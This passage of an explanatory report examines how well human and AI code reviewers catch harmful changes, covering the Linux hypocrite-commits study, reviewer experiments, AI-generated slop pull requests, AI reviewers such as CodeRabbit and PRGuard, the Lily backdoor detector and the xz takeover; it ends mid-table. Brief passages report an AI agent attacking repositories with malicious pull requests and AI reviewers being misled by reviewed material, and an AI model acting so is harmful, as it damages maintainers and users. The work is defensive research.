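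Wu and Lu replied that they had studied a process, not individuals, had collected no personal data, and had kept the patches short and tied to real bugs so that the work would be of some use. They acknowledged that they had not applied to the review board at the start, because they did not consider the project research on people. The board later granted an exemption, and the university continued to hold that the study was not human-subjects research. Wu and Lu apologised for wasting maintainers' time.

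Their decision not to ask for consent is harder to defend. Lu, Wu and a colleague explained in *An open letter to the Linux community* (Lu, 2021) that they had not asked permission because maintainers would then have been "on the lookout for the hypocrite patches". A warning would indeed have changed the result. One reader, Giacomo Tesio, thanked the researchers and hoped that others would run similar tests without telling anyone, because people who knew of a test would keep such failures from coming to light. The developer Willy Tarreau answered that the people being tested review patches in their spare time in the evenings. He wrote that everyone already knew the kernel needed more reviewers, and that showing it again helped nobody.

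Tesio's point explains why an unannounced test would be informative, but it does not show that these researchers were entitled to run one. The study burdened volunteers, and three patches were too few to produce a reliable estimate. The researchers also relied on their own ability to stop a harmful patch in time, and they misjudged what at least one of the patches did.

The authors withdrew the paper on 26 April 2021. According to Kroah-Hartman, the IEEE, the professional body behind the conference, was hours away from revoking it. On 6 May, the IEEE stated that the paper had violated its ethical guidelines.

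The Board then wrote rules for future researchers, and Cook (2022), in *[PATCH] Documentation/process: Add Researcher Guidelines*, proposed them in February 2022. The Linux kernel documentation's *Researcher Guidelines* now allow anyone to study public code, commits and mailing lists. Researchers must fully disclose any experiment on developers' behaviour to the individuals involved and get their explicit agreement. Researchers who send patches must also explain how they found the problem, why their change is correct and how they tested it.

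### Testing review with consent

A project can learn a lot about how well its review works without planting flawed changes. The Board's second look at old commits found 39 uncorrected mistakes, and a smaller project could do the same with a random sample of merged changes. Reviewers who had not seen the changes before would check them again, and the maintainers would count the problems that the original review had missed. This takes volunteers' time, but it deceives nobody and improves the software.

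Measuring how often reviewers catch a known flaw requires showing them one, much as companies test staff by sending them fake phishing emails. In the LWN discussion, the commenter amacater pointed out that a senior person will have authorised a phishing test and that employees have usually accepted terms that allow it. Volunteer maintainers have not accepted such terms, so a project would have to ask each of them for consent.

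People who agree to take part could be told the purpose of the exercise, the several-month period in which it will run, the most time it will take and what will happen to the results. They do not need to know which changes are part of it. They should decide before they sign up whether withholding that detail is compatible with full disclosure, and they should be free to leave at any point. If university researchers are involved, their review board should approve the plan before the exercise starts.

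The exercise should take place in a private copy of the repository that cannot publish releases, so that users' safety does not depend on someone sending a warning email in time. A coordinator who is not reviewing could reuse flaws that the project's maintainers have already found and fixed, so that nobody has to devise a new harmful change. Most of the changes under review should be ordinary, correct ones, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. The coordinator would record the share of flawed changes that reviewers stopped, whether they had identified the actual flaw, and the share of good changes that they wrongly refused. Afterwards, the coordinator would go through the answers with the participants and publish only totals.

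Participants will probably be more alert during the exercise, so it will tend to overstate how much they normally catch. It also needs many more than three cases. If reviewers stopped 24 of 30 flawed changes, the estimated detection rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 61% to 92%. Few safety tools have enough maintainers to repeat an exercise of that size often. Several projects could pool their results, or rely partly on controlled studies in which developers agree to review prepared code.

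## What human reviewers catch and miss

Researchers have already run controlled studies of this kind with ordinary security flaws. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 developers the same code, which contained two flaws, and varied the instructions. Of the 33 developers who got no special instructions, one found the first flaw and seven found the second. Developers asked to look for security problems did far better, but about half still missed the first flaw and about four in ten missed the second.

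### An experiment with 150 reviewers

The code was 160 lines of Java that registered users for a web service. The researchers wrote it for the experiment so that no participant would already know it. They told participants to assume that it compiled and passed all its tests, which put them in much the same position as a maintainer reviewing code that has just passed continuous integration.

The first flaw was that the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file if the database returned an error. The second was that it used MD5, an old method, to hash passwords. Websites usually store passwords in a scrambled form called a hash, so that someone who steals the database can't simply read them, but MD5 is so quick to compute that an attacker can try huge numbers of guesses. The mistake was a single wrong constant. Neither flaw was unusual, and two security engineers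 who tried the task in advance found both.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group got no special instructions. Another learned that the review was about security and got a definition of a vulnerability. The other two got the same security information plus a checklist. One checklist had 22 questions, adapted from a well-known list by the software security foundation OWASP, and the other had seven, all relevant to the code under review.

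| Group | Participants | Found the password leak | Found the weak hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Asked to look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Asked, with 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Asked, with 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(The paper prints 61% for the last figure, but 28 of 41 is 68%.)

In the paper, 8 of the 33 unprompted participants found at least one flaw (24%), compared with 84 of the 117 prompted participants (72%), so the probability tripled. The paper describes prompted developers as eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability, but this is a ratio of odds, which people easily misread as a ratio of probabilities. The odds are the number of people who found a flaw divided by the number who didn't, and they rose about eightfold, from 8/25 to 84/33. A project that asked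 its reviewers to think about security would be disappointed if it expected eight times as many catches, though tripling them would still be a very good improvement from a short instruction.

Neither checklist made a statistically significant difference beyond the effect of the instruction, but the groups were small. On the weak hash, the seven-item checklist did 7 percentage points better than the instruction alone, with a 95% confidence interval from about 13 points worse to 28 points better. That rules out a further gain as large as the 40 points from the instruction itself, but not a modest gain or loss. Some participants also said they had ignored the checklist or read it only after finishing the review.

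Participants' explanations suggest that attention and knowledge both mattered. Unprompted reviewers who missed the password leak most often said they had focused on something other than security, such as readability. The only unprompted reviewer who found the leak worked for a bank that warns its staff about this kind of problem. Lack of knowledge was the most common explanation for missing the weak hash, even among reviewers who had been looking for security problems. Asking reviewers to think about security directs their attention, but it doesn't give them the knowledge that MD5 is broken. A few participants assumed the problem would be handled elsewhere. One wrote, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." Another expected a different part of the software to set the algorithm.

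Because the researchers assigned the groups at random, the instruction very probably caused most of the difference. But the rates may not hold in a real project. Of the 522 people who opened the experiment, 357 did not finish, and those who stayed may have been more patient than most. Every participant also had something to find, whereas most real changes contain no security flaw. The results include the flaws reviewers found but not the harmless code they wrongly criticised, and reviewers who are looking for flaws probably raise more false alarms too.

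Braz and some of the same colleagues published an earlier experiment in 2021, which the 2022 paper summarises. Developers reviewed code that failed to check properly whether the data it received was valid, a common flaw that is easy to detect. Several missed it, but a significant share of those found it on a second look, after the researchers told them that the code contained a vulnerability. Since everyone got the warning, the experiment could not separate the warning's effect from the benefit of reading the code twice. The 2022 experiment used separate groups, which removes most of that doubt.

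A second reviewer would help. If two prompted reviewers each had an independent 46% chance of finding the password leak, at least one would find it 71% of the time. On the same assumption, at least one of two unprompted reviewers would find the weak hash 38% of the time. The real benefit may be smaller, because reviewers trained in the same place tend to have the same gaps, and two people who don't know that MD5 is broken will both miss it. NVIDIA and Microsoft promise only one human reviewer for each pull request to their safety tools.

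### Flaws that passed review at Chromium OS

*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) uses records from Chromium OS, a large open-source operating system whose developers must review and approve every change. These records show what happens over years of routine work, which experiments cannot. Using a method from medicine called a case-control study, the researchers compared reviews that had caught a security flaw with reviews that had let one through, and looked for differences between them.

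To find reviews in which someone had caught a security flaw, the researchers searched 404,878 review requests from March 2011 to March 2019 for comments containing any of 105 security-related words. They read the 1,337 most promising comments and confirmed 516 such reviews. To find reviews that had missed flaws, they traced 239 security bugs that the project later fixed back to the 374 changes that introduced them and the reviews that approved those changes.

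Reviewers tended to catch flaws visible within a few lines of code, such as a wrongly calculated buffer size. They were more likely to miss flaws that show up only when the program runs or that require understanding a larger part of it. The researchers built a statistical model from 18 attributes of each review, nine of which mattered. Given one review that had caught a flaw and one that had missed one, the model could tell which was which 91% of the time on the same data the researchers had used to fit it.

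Reviewers were generally more likely to catch a flaw when the review took longer and when the reviewer and the developer had often reviewed each other's work, and less likely when the change was spread over more of the codebase. They were also more likely to catch a flaw in a bug fix than in another kind of change, which is mildly reassuring because the University of Minnesota's patches were presented as bug fixes.

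More surprisingly, developers who had done more reviews were more likely to miss flaws. Experience may make people careless, but the most experienced reviewers may also get the hardest changes or have the least time for each. It's unclear from the records alone which explanation is right. The association between longer reviews and catching flaws is also hard to interpret. When a reviewer finds a flaw, the author has to revise the change and resubmit it, which makes the review longer. If that explains most of the association, telling reviewers to take more time would achieve little.

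The researchers collected the two groups through separate searches, so their relative size reflects the searches as much as the reviewers. Dividing 516 by the total of 890 reviews therefore doesn't show that reviewers catch 58% of flaws. Flaws that nobody has yet discovered appear in neither group. Wu and Lu's figure for the Linux kernel has the same limitation.

Paul and colleagues counted a flaw as caught only if the author acknowledged it or made the recommended change, so their study shows little about what happens after a reviewer raises a problem. If a reviewer raised a real problem and then gave way to the author, the review would not count as a success, and it could count as a failure if someone fixed the flaw later. A project that wants to improve its reviews would need to separate these cases from flaws the reviewer never noticed, because more training in spotting flaws won't help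 reviewers who notice them but give way.

### Review load in 2026

Both studies predate the spread of AI coding agents. A contributor can now produce a plausible pull request in minutes without understanding the project, but a maintainer still has to decide whether to merge it. Maintainers call the worst of these submissions "AI slop", low-quality AI output that is easy to produce but takes other people's time to deal with.

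*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular GitHub repositories for pull requests with titles or labels that marked them as slop. Removing false matches left 1,786 pull requests from 76 repositories. The monthly number rose from 13 in September 2025 to 342 in May 2026 and stayed close to that level in June and July. Two projects account for about 42% of the total: Transformers, the AI company Hugging Face's library of models, and Click, a Python library for building command-line programs. Half of the affected repositories had fewer than five such pull requests in the two years studied.

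These numbers are a lower bound, because they leave out bad pull requests that maintainers closed without using the word "slop" or a similar one. In the sample, 97.9% of the pull requests were closed without being merged, half of them within about six and a half hours. The sample includes only pull requests that someone had recognised as slop, so the 97.9% doesn't measure how often maintainers catch bad changes. Any bad AI-written change that a maintainer took for a good one would be missing.

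The reasons for rejection also provide little information about security. In 439 cases, maintainers gave no reason. In 117, the only reason was that the pull request looked AI-generated, and in 64 the maintainer explained that the change did not fix the problem. Maintainers suspected malicious code in just three. As far as they could tell, most of what they recognised as slop was a nuisance, not an attack. But someone who closes a pull request because of its style has probably not examined it closely enough to know whether it is malicious.

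A Linux Foundation survey suggests a much larger burden. Its 234 respondents estimated that about one in four incoming pull requests was low-quality or AI-generated, according to *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026). In projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to a third, and maintainers of large projects named burnout as their main worry. The survey's category combines bad code with AI-written code that may be good, and the estimates depend on respondents' impressions. Raskin and his co-authors counted only explicit marks, so the two figures don't conflict. The actual amount of bad code probably lies between them.

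AI tools may also save reviewers some time. Users told the Linux Foundation that, by their own estimates, AI roughly halved the time they spent writing code and cut review time by more than 40%. If these estimates are roughly right, AI has sped up writing code more than reviewing it. The savings were smaller for harder work, and about one in five developers said AI slowed them down on the most complex tasks.

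*AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports the views of six authors writing for the Technology Policy Council of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computing. They accept that the quality of AI contributions may improve, but they expect the volume to remain a burden because a person still has to assess each one. They also point out that open-source projects govern themselves separately, which makes it hard to collect figures on AI's effects across all of them.

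Good contributions can also add to reviewers' load, as they have at curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. Its lead developer, Stenberg, wrote in October that invented vulnerability reports had practically stopped since the spring and that the harder challenge was now "high volume, high quality" (Stenberg, 2026, *ignore the slop*). Pull requests were more mixed. In his weekly email of 24 October 2026, he described a steep rise in AI-assisted ones over about a month and suspected that some contributors did not understand what their agents had produced. Yet by 21 November, curl had merged code from a record number of people for one year, more than 200. In his email of 5 December, Stenberg welcomed the newcomers but said that he now had to spend more time reviewing, commenting and merging.

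curl's review guide reduces some of this work by letting automated tools and tests take the first rounds on a new pull request. Human reviewers then begin by helping the contributor to understand any failures, so a pull request that fails its checks still takes some of their time. The guide also calls for at least one experienced maintainer to review every change before it goes in. Automated checks therefore relieve people of the errors that a machine can find, but each pull request that passes still needs a full review. curl also allows each contributor only two open pull requests at once.

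### From workload to missed flaws

The evidence that review has become more work is fairly good. Besides the counts and the survey, Raskin and colleagues cite an earlier study of 294 repositories in which the number of pull requests rose in 2025 and the share that maintainers merged fell. It is plausible that overworked reviewers now miss more flaws, but none of this research tested that. A test would need to compare the flaws that got through before and after the workload rose.

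In the 2022 experiment, participants who spent longer on the review were more likely to find the password leak, and those who reported longer interruptions were less likely to find it. But the researchers did not assign review times, and careful people may both take longer and find more. Neither association was statistically significant for the weak hash. More time would not have helped a participant who didn't know that MD5 was a bad choice, unless they used it to look the answer up.

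The longer a maintainer needs to recognise slop, the more time it takes from other reviews. For example, a maintainer with ten hours a week for 20 worthwhile pull requests can spend 30 minutes on each. Suppose seven bad ones also arrive, about a quarter of the total. If the maintainer can dismiss each in five minutes, 28 minutes remain for each good one, and the loss hardly matters. If each takes half an hour to recognise, less than 20 minutes remain. Better-written slop could therefore do more harm than obvious slop, even if there were less of it. Projects closed half of the marked pull requests within six and a half hours, but that figure doesn't help with this calculation because it measures elapsed time, not time spent reviewing.

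Overloaded maintainers can also delay or reject contributions instead of reading them less carefully. When security reports took up too much time in May, Stenberg told curl's mailing list that several pull requests would have to wait for the next release cycle, though they were probably or certainly in good shape. Delay protects the quality of review, but in a guardrail project it could leave users without a rule against a new attack for weeks. Rejecting more outside work keeps out some good changes along with the bad ones.

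According to Zorz, some maintainers handle AI-assisted code by trusting the contributors they know, and about a quarter have no check for it. Trusting familiar people is an understandable way to save time, but it removes scrutiny from the contributors who could do the most damage if they turned hostile or lost control of their accounts.

Reviewer overload could leave merged code safer in one project and less safe in another. A maintainer could check by having people re-examine random samples of merged changes from a quiet period and a busy one, without telling them which period each change came from. If the changes were similar in size and difficulty but those from the busy period contained clearly more mistakes, overload would be a likely cause.

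### Changed thresholds, rules and examples

None of this research had people review changes to a guardrail. The weak hash is the nearest case, because the entire flaw was one wrong value in otherwise working code. About a fifth of unprompted reviewers noticed it, compared with about six in ten of those asked to look for security problems.

A bad threshold is probably harder to recognise than the use of MD5, which is a poor way to protect passwords in any program. Many of the people who spotted MD5 already knew that. The right threshold differs from one guardrail to another, so nobody can know as a general rule that 0.8 is a bad one. A reviewer who sees a contributor change 0.7 to 0.8 can't tell from the pull request whether the tool will miss ten more attacks in every thousand or 300 more.

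In the Chromium OS results, reviewers tended to miss flaws that appear only when the program runs. They may miss a harmful change to a guardrail's threshold for the same reason, since its effect on the detection rate appears only when someone runs the tool on examples. The comparison is loose, though, because an operating system is a very different kind of program from a guardrail.

Detection rules are easier to judge by reading, at least in part, because a reviewer can think of messages that a text pattern should match and check whether it does. But the reviewer may overlook the same messages that the rule's author did.

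A reviewer who knows the language can see when a volunteer has carelessly labelled a threat as harmless in a training example, but will find it much harder to predict what a classifier will learn from that example. Reviewers can also miss wrong labels in large batches if they read only a sample. If five of 500 new examples have the wrong label and a reviewer reads 50 at random, the chance of seeing at least one of the five is about 41%. To have a 95% chance, the reviewer would need to read about 225.

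Unlike the participants in the experiment, guardrail maintainers work on security every day, so they may not need a reminder to think about it. But many of their pull requests arrive as fixes for false alarms, which draws attention to the harmless messages that the tool will stop blocking. A project could counter this by asking reviewers each time which attacks the old version caught that the new one will miss. The results from Braz and colleagues give some reason to expect this question to help, at least when the reviewer knows enough to answer it.

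To evaluate a new threshold, a reviewer will usually need measurements as well as judgement. Human judgement is more useful for deciding whether the project wants the change at all, whether the contributor's explanation makes sense and whether the pull request contains something unrelated to its stated purpose. In *A human in control* (2026), Stenberg similarly credits human reviewers with keeping proposed changes to curl on track. A maintainer who can't tell what a new threshold will do can still refuse to merge it until someone has measured the effect.

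## What automated reviewers catch and miss

Maintainers can leave part of the reading to software, and that software has improved quickly. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (2025) found that GitHub's AI reviewer seldom commented on code with known vulnerabilities, and that most of its comments had little to do with the vulnerabilities. In October 2026, *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested newer models on 265 changes that had each introduced a security flaw. Grok 4.6 found 78% of the flaws, Claude Opus 5.5 found 74% and Claude Sonnet 5 found 59%. The two tests used different code, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of the progress.

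Models that missed a flaw rarely returned an empty review. Opus missed 69 flaws, but only six of those reviews were blank. If a review raises the wrong complaint, the maintainer may ask the contributor to fix that problem and then merge the code with the real flaw still in it. A good test of automated review therefore has to record whether the tool found the right problem, as well as whether it objected.

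### What each kind of tool examines

Static analysis tools search code for predefined patterns without running it. Inspect Evals, for example, runs one called zizmor on the scripts that automate its checks, and the zizmor check fails on any finding that nobody has explicitly waived. Such tools are quick and consistent, but they miss problems that their rules don't describe.

In AI code review, a language model looks for problems in a proposed change. Tools differ in what else they give the model. The monitoring company Datadog built a reviewer that receives the changed lines and some details, such as the author's name, and classifies the change as malicious or benign. In Anthropic's *Code Review*, several AI agents examine the change alongside the whole codebase, each looking for a different kind of problem. A further step tries to discard false findings. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a benchmark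 of 584 known defects, also supplies the full repository, because review depends on context outside the changed lines.

Behavioural comparison runs the old and new versions of a program on the same inputs and reports differences in what they do. It works even if nobody understands the code. But it can reveal only differences that those inputs trigger and the tool records.

If a contributor raises a guardrail's threshold from 0.7 to 0.8, static analysis will probably flag nothing, since 0.8 is a valid number. An AI reviewer could point out that the change makes the filter less strict and ask for a justification, but neither tool measures how many more attacks will get through.

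### How MalPR-Bench works

The August 2026 benchmark MalPR-Bench separately scores whether a reviewer objects to a pull request and whether it correctly identifies the problem. For *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 89 harmful pull requests and 50 harmless controls from 44 repositories.

| Origin of the cases | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete security fixes in project histories, used to develop the researchers' own reviewer | 14 | 0 |
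| Incomplete security fixes from other projects' histories | 19 | 6 |
| Published security fixes with one protection left out | 7 | 7 |
| Published security fixes with one protection reversed | 37 | 37 |
| Previously unknown flaws that the researchers' reviewer had found | 12 | 0 |

The paper uses "malicious" to describe the effect of the 89 pull requests. The incomplete fixes came from real projects in which a first repair left a related weakness open, and nothing suggests that their developers meant harm.

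The researchers drew the 44 cases based on published fixes from 3,688 security advisories from 2025. They kept only those that covered access-control flaws in web software and met their other criteria, so the results may not apply to other kinds of flaw. Each of these cases has a control that contains the complete fix. A tool that objects to any change near a permission check would catch the harmful version but also wrongly flag the control.

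Before grading, the researchers specified the flaw in each harmful case, the evidence a correct review must cite and the alternative explanations they would accept. They then recorded whether the tool blocked the change, whether it named the flaw and whether it supported that diagnosis with the right evidence. Two language models graded the diagnoses with the tools' identities hidden. Two people settled the cases where the models' grades differed and checked some of those where they matched.

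One case shows why the separate scores matter. A change to an automation platform let users resume a saved task by giving its identifier, without checking that the task belonged to their project. CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, blocked the change because of an unrelated problem with how the interface displayed secrets. A benchmark that scored only the verdict would count this as a success, but fixing the reported problem would have left one project's data open to users of another.

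### CodeRabbit, CodeQL and PRGuard

CodeRabbit has more than 300,000 installations on GitHub and is one of the two AI reviewers that NeMo Guardrails uses. Chen and colleagues compared it with PRGuard, a reviewer they built.

PRGuard first uses conventional software to collect code connected to the change and a language model to describe what the change does, without yet proposing a flaw. It then searches a small library of security mechanisms, which the researchers derived from the 14 development cases, and uses any matches to fetch more code. Next, the model proposes specific vulnerabilities, and a separate call to the model tests each one against the repository. PRGuard blocks the change if the evidence supports a vulnerability, comments if the evidence is incomplete, and otherwise approves the change.

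The researchers ran both tools on 31 of the harmful pull requests. They counted CodeRabbit as blocking a pull request if it rated any security problem critical or major. CodeRabbit blocked 24 of the 31 and named the real flaw in 16. PRGuard, using DeepSeek v4-pro, blocked 22 and named the real flaw in 22. In 14 of the 31 cases, the flaw was that a necessary check was missing. Both tools blocked nine of these, but CodeRabbit named the missing check in only three, while PRGuard named it in nine.

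CodeQL, a static analysis tool, did much worse. Its standard security queries applied to 21 of the 31 cases, but they found none of the flaws and produced one unrelated alert. General-purpose queries cannot easily express who should have access to what in a particular application.

The comparison between CodeRabbit and PRGuard is less favourable to PRGuard than the totals suggest, because PRGuard had supplied 12 of the cases.

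| Cases | CodeRabbit blocked | CodeRabbit named the flaw | PRGuard blocked | PRGuard named the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 from project histories | 14 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 12 that PRGuard had discovered | 10 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| All 31 | 24 | 16 | 22 | 22 |

PRGuard's whole lead over CodeRabbit comes from flaws it had already found once. On the other 19 cases, the two tools identified the same number of flaws. If success also requires blocking the contribution and giving the right evidence, CodeRabbit succeeded on 12 of the 19 and PRGuard on nine. PRGuard had also previously found at least seven of the nine missing checks it identified.

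The researchers acknowledge part of this problem. They had found the 12 cases by running PRGuard with GPT-5.5, so they report that version's score only for context and base the comparison on the DeepSeek version. But both versions share stages and a library, so the DeepSeek version's score probably benefits from how the cases were selected too. The researchers also ran the comparison on their own benchmark, and PRGuard's superiority remains unproven.

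CodeRabbit can block a change for the wrong reason, and this finding does not depend on PRGuard's score. It did so in two of its 14 blocks on cases from project histories and six of its 10 on the discoveries. Missing checks were much more common among the discoveries, which may explain the difference. But with only 14 missing-check cases in all, CodeRabbit's true rate of naming such flaws could plausibly be from about 5% to 51%.

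### Removed and omitted protections

In 37 cases based on published fixes, the pull request visibly removed an existing protection. PRGuard named the flaw in all 37, with both DeepSeek and GPT-5.5. In the seven cases where the pull request left out a necessary protection, PRGuard named the flaw in three with each model. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for three out of seven is wide, from about 10% to 82%. But the interval for 37 out of 37 starts at about 91%, so the true rate is probably lower for omitted protections than for removed ones.

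A removed protection is easier to find than one that was never added, because the deleted line appears in the pull request. To find an omission, a reviewer has to know what should have been there. If nine pages of a web shop check that an order belongs to the customer and a new tenth page doesn't, the new page may look fine until the reviewer compares it with the others.

With GPT-5.5, PRGuard named the flaw in 37 changes but blocked only 26 of them. It did not block the other 11, mostly because it did not back up those findings with enough evidence. A maintainer who read the reviews could have learned of these flaws, but a project that automatically merged whatever PRGuard didn't block would have let them in.

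CodeRabbit had particular difficulty with flaws that involved code outside the changed files. It named 16 of 24 flaws when the evidence was in files that the pull request touched, and none of seven when the evidence was elsewhere. The researchers also compared the full PRGuard system with a version that saw only the changed lines, using 12 cases with a missing protection. The full system blocked six cases instead of one with GPT-5.5, and five instead of none with DeepSeek. The two versions differed in other ways too, so the extra context may not explain the whole improvement.

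An AI reviewer can miss a flaw even when it can search the whole repository. The researchers also gave seven flawed pull requests to OpenAI's Codex agent, with access to all the files, and ran it twice on each. Codex named the flaw in three of the four cases where the evidence was in a file that the pull request changed. In the other three cases, the evidence was in comparable code elsewhere, and Codex never named the flaw, although it blocked the change in four of the six runs. The researchers chose these cases deliberately, so the results don't give a general success rate, but they suggest that maintainers should direct an AI reviewer to the relevant comparison, such as the other places where a project applies the same check.

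### False alarms and changing verdicts

PRGuard wrongly blocked five of the 50 controls with GPT-5.5 and four with DeepSeek. A rate of 8% to 10% would be a serious nuisance in daily use, but these controls were all security fixes, and spelling corrections should cause fewer false alarms. CodeRabbit blocked none of its controls, but it received only six, so its true false-alarm rate on such changes could be as high as 46%.

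In ordinary use, CodeRabbit produces many comments that developers do not want. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) found that developers accepted 36.4% of its comments and rejected 56.3%, often because the suggestion was invalid or did not fit the project's practices. The accepted share had grown over time. Invalid comments still take time to handle, particularly in projects such as NeMo Guardrails that require contributors to deal with every comment.

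*Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, by Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues, reports that Datadog cut its own reviewer's false alarm rate from over 10% to below 0.03% in six months. The company credits better instructions, more labelled examples and exceptions for patterns it considered safe. At nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, this would mean a fall from about 1,000 false alarms a week to about three.

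Datadog also reports an accuracy above 99.3% and a balanced accuracy above 93.5%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless changes correctly let through. A balanced accuracy of 93.5% could mean a detection rate as low as 87%, if there were no false alarms, so the tool could have missed up to about one malicious change in eight. Datadog sells this product, and the attacks it describes were mostly overt, such as code that steals passwords. The tool looks for malicious intent, so it isn't designed to flag an honest volunteer's change that accidentally weakens a filter.

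Outsiders do submit malicious changes. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper report that Datadog found some in two of its public repositories in early 2026, after an AI agent called hackerbot-claw attacked those repositories.

AI reviewers may also give different verdicts on the same change. When Chen and colleagues ran PRGuard a second time on the 44 harmful changes based on published fixes, the decision on whether to block changed in eight cases with GPT-5.5 and in 11 with DeepSeek. Whether it named the flaw changed in only two and three cases, respectively. A warning could therefore disappear between two reviews without the contributor having fixed anything, so a maintainer should not treat a later approval as cancelling an earlier finding.

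### Comparing two versions as they run

A backdoor is a hidden function that gives access or special powers to anyone who knows the secret trigger. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, present Lily, a tool that looks for backdoors when a project accepts a commit or publishes a release. Lily builds on their earlier detector, ROSA, which often needed several hours and usually raised several false alarms per run.

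Lily tests the new version of a program by fuzzing, which means running it on large numbers of automatically varied inputs. When an input reaches new parts of the code, Lily records which types of request the program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. It compares this set of requests with those the program makes on inputs saved from earlier testing. If the set is unusual, Lily runs the old version on the same input. It raises an alarm only if the old version behaves differently, then shows the maintainer which changed lines are responsible.

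Kokkonis and his co-authors tested Lily on 13 programs with one backdoor each. Three backdoors came from real attacks, and the other ten were synthetic. They ran each test 20 times because fuzzing is partly random.

| | Backdoored versions | Runs that caught the backdoor | Harmless versions | Runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 13 | 90% | 432 | 0.2% |
| Releases | 50 | 83% | 50 | 4.3% |

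Lily raised far fewer false alarms when it flagged only behaviour that was both unusual and absent from the old version. Flagging any behaviour that the old version lacked caused false alarms in 58% of runs on harmless releases, and flagging any unusual behaviour caused them in 20%. Of the full tool's 43 false alarms on releases, 40 came from a single sound library.

A run of Lily takes ten minutes on four processor cores with 16 GiB of memory, about what GitHub's standard test machines provide. It also saves reading time. In 2011, attackers replaced a release of the file server vsFTPd with a backdoored one. The tampered release differed from the previous one by 1,407 lines, and Lily narrowed these to seven.

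Lily caught every backdoor in at least one of the 20 runs, but a project that ran it only once could miss a backdoor. On releases of the image library libpng, it succeeded in only 39% of runs. The 50 backdoored releases contain only 13 distinct backdoors, planted in different versions, so they provide less independent evidence than 50 separate attacks would. The researchers have not yet tried Lily on live projects, which would require the maintainers' cooperation and years of observation.

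Lily needs a fuzzing harness, a piece of code that feeds inputs to the program, and its results were worse where the harness was immature. A guardrail project could use Lily to look for backdoors in the conventional software the project relies on. But Lily does not measure protection against harmful messages, because a guardrail that catches fewer threats may make the same requests to the operating system as before.

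### Automated review in a safety tool

Projects can now let an AI reviewer's approval replace a person's. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced on 1 September that Copilot's approval could count towards the approvals a repository requires. The feature is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. A safety project should leave it off for detection rules, thresholds, training examples and the sample configurations that users copy. Anthropic is more cautious with its reviewer, whose findings neither approve nor block a change.

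AI reviewers can also be misled by the material they review, which is another reason to keep a person in charge of the decision.

The maintainer should read the findings as well as the verdict. After a contributor fixes a reported problem, the maintainer should re-examine the whole change, because the first review may have blocked it for the wrong reason. A review without findings is even weaker evidence, since the change may be safe or may have a flaw that depends on code the tool never compared with it.

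Cost may limit how often volunteers can use the more thorough tools. A review from Anthropic's service takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25, so 100 reviews a month would cost $1,500 to $2,500. Outsiders usually submit pull requests from forks, which the service reviews only when someone with write access asks. Opus 5.5 was cheaper in the October test, taking 1.4 minutes per change at an estimated cost of $0.44. A project could run a cheap review on every change and save the expensive one for changes to code that affects protection.

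Anthropic's service also accepts written instructions from the project about what to flag. A guardrail's maintainers could tell it to list the other places that apply the same check, and to flag any new threshold submitted without detection and false positive rates for the old and new versions. The AI reviewer can flag missing rates, but someone still has to run the tests that produce them.

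## How the xz attacker earned trust and reduced checks

Human and automated reviewers can stop a harmful change only if the contributor needs someone else's approval. In early 2024, an attacker who no longer needed approval put a backdoor into XZ Utils, data compression software that comes with most versions of Linux. Under the name Jia Tan, this person or group had spent more than two years helping an overworked volunteer maintain the software, and by then could change its files and publish its releases. On many servers, the backdoor would have let the attacker run commands without logging in.

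Jia Tan also wrote three smaller changes that weakened protections in the archive library libarchive, Google's testing service OSS-Fuzz and XZ Utils itself. These changes are more like what could go wrong in a guardrail than the backdoor is, because the software kept working but protected people less. Analysts regard the change to XZ Utils as sabotage, but nobody has established the intent behind the other two.

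### From first patch to release manager

Lasse Collin had worked on the xz file format and its software since 2005, and described XZ Utils as an unpaid hobby. Russ Cox (2024), in *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, dates Jia Tan's first patch, which added a settings file for text editors, to 29 October 2021. Jia Tan then sent other small patches that still look harmless, and Collin first merged one in February 2022.

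That April, an account called Jigar Kumar began to complain on the project's mailing list that one of Jia Tan's patches had not been merged, although Collin had already merged four others. In May, an account called Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of the software. Collin apologised for being slow. He wrote that his resources were too limited and that Jia Tan might have a bigger role in future. In June, Kumar wrote that nothing would progress until the project had a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health issues had limited what he could do. Ens expressed sympathy, then asked why Collin didn't pass one of the two versions to someone else. On 29 June, Collin called Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

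Kumar and Ens were probably fake. Russ Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who observed that many of the email addresses involved appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, published on Securelist, the security company Kaspersky's research site, points to similar spelling and grammar mistakes in the messages of Kumar, Ens and Jia Tan. These similarities suggest that one person wrote all the messages, but don't prove it. Collin couldn't easily have known at the time that Kumar and Ens were fake, because he really was behind with his work, and real users also send impatient emails about free software.

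Over the next year and a half, Jia Tan took over one task after another. Russ Cox's timeline includes these steps:

| Date | What Jia Tan had gained |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | Bug reports, through an email address shared with Collin |
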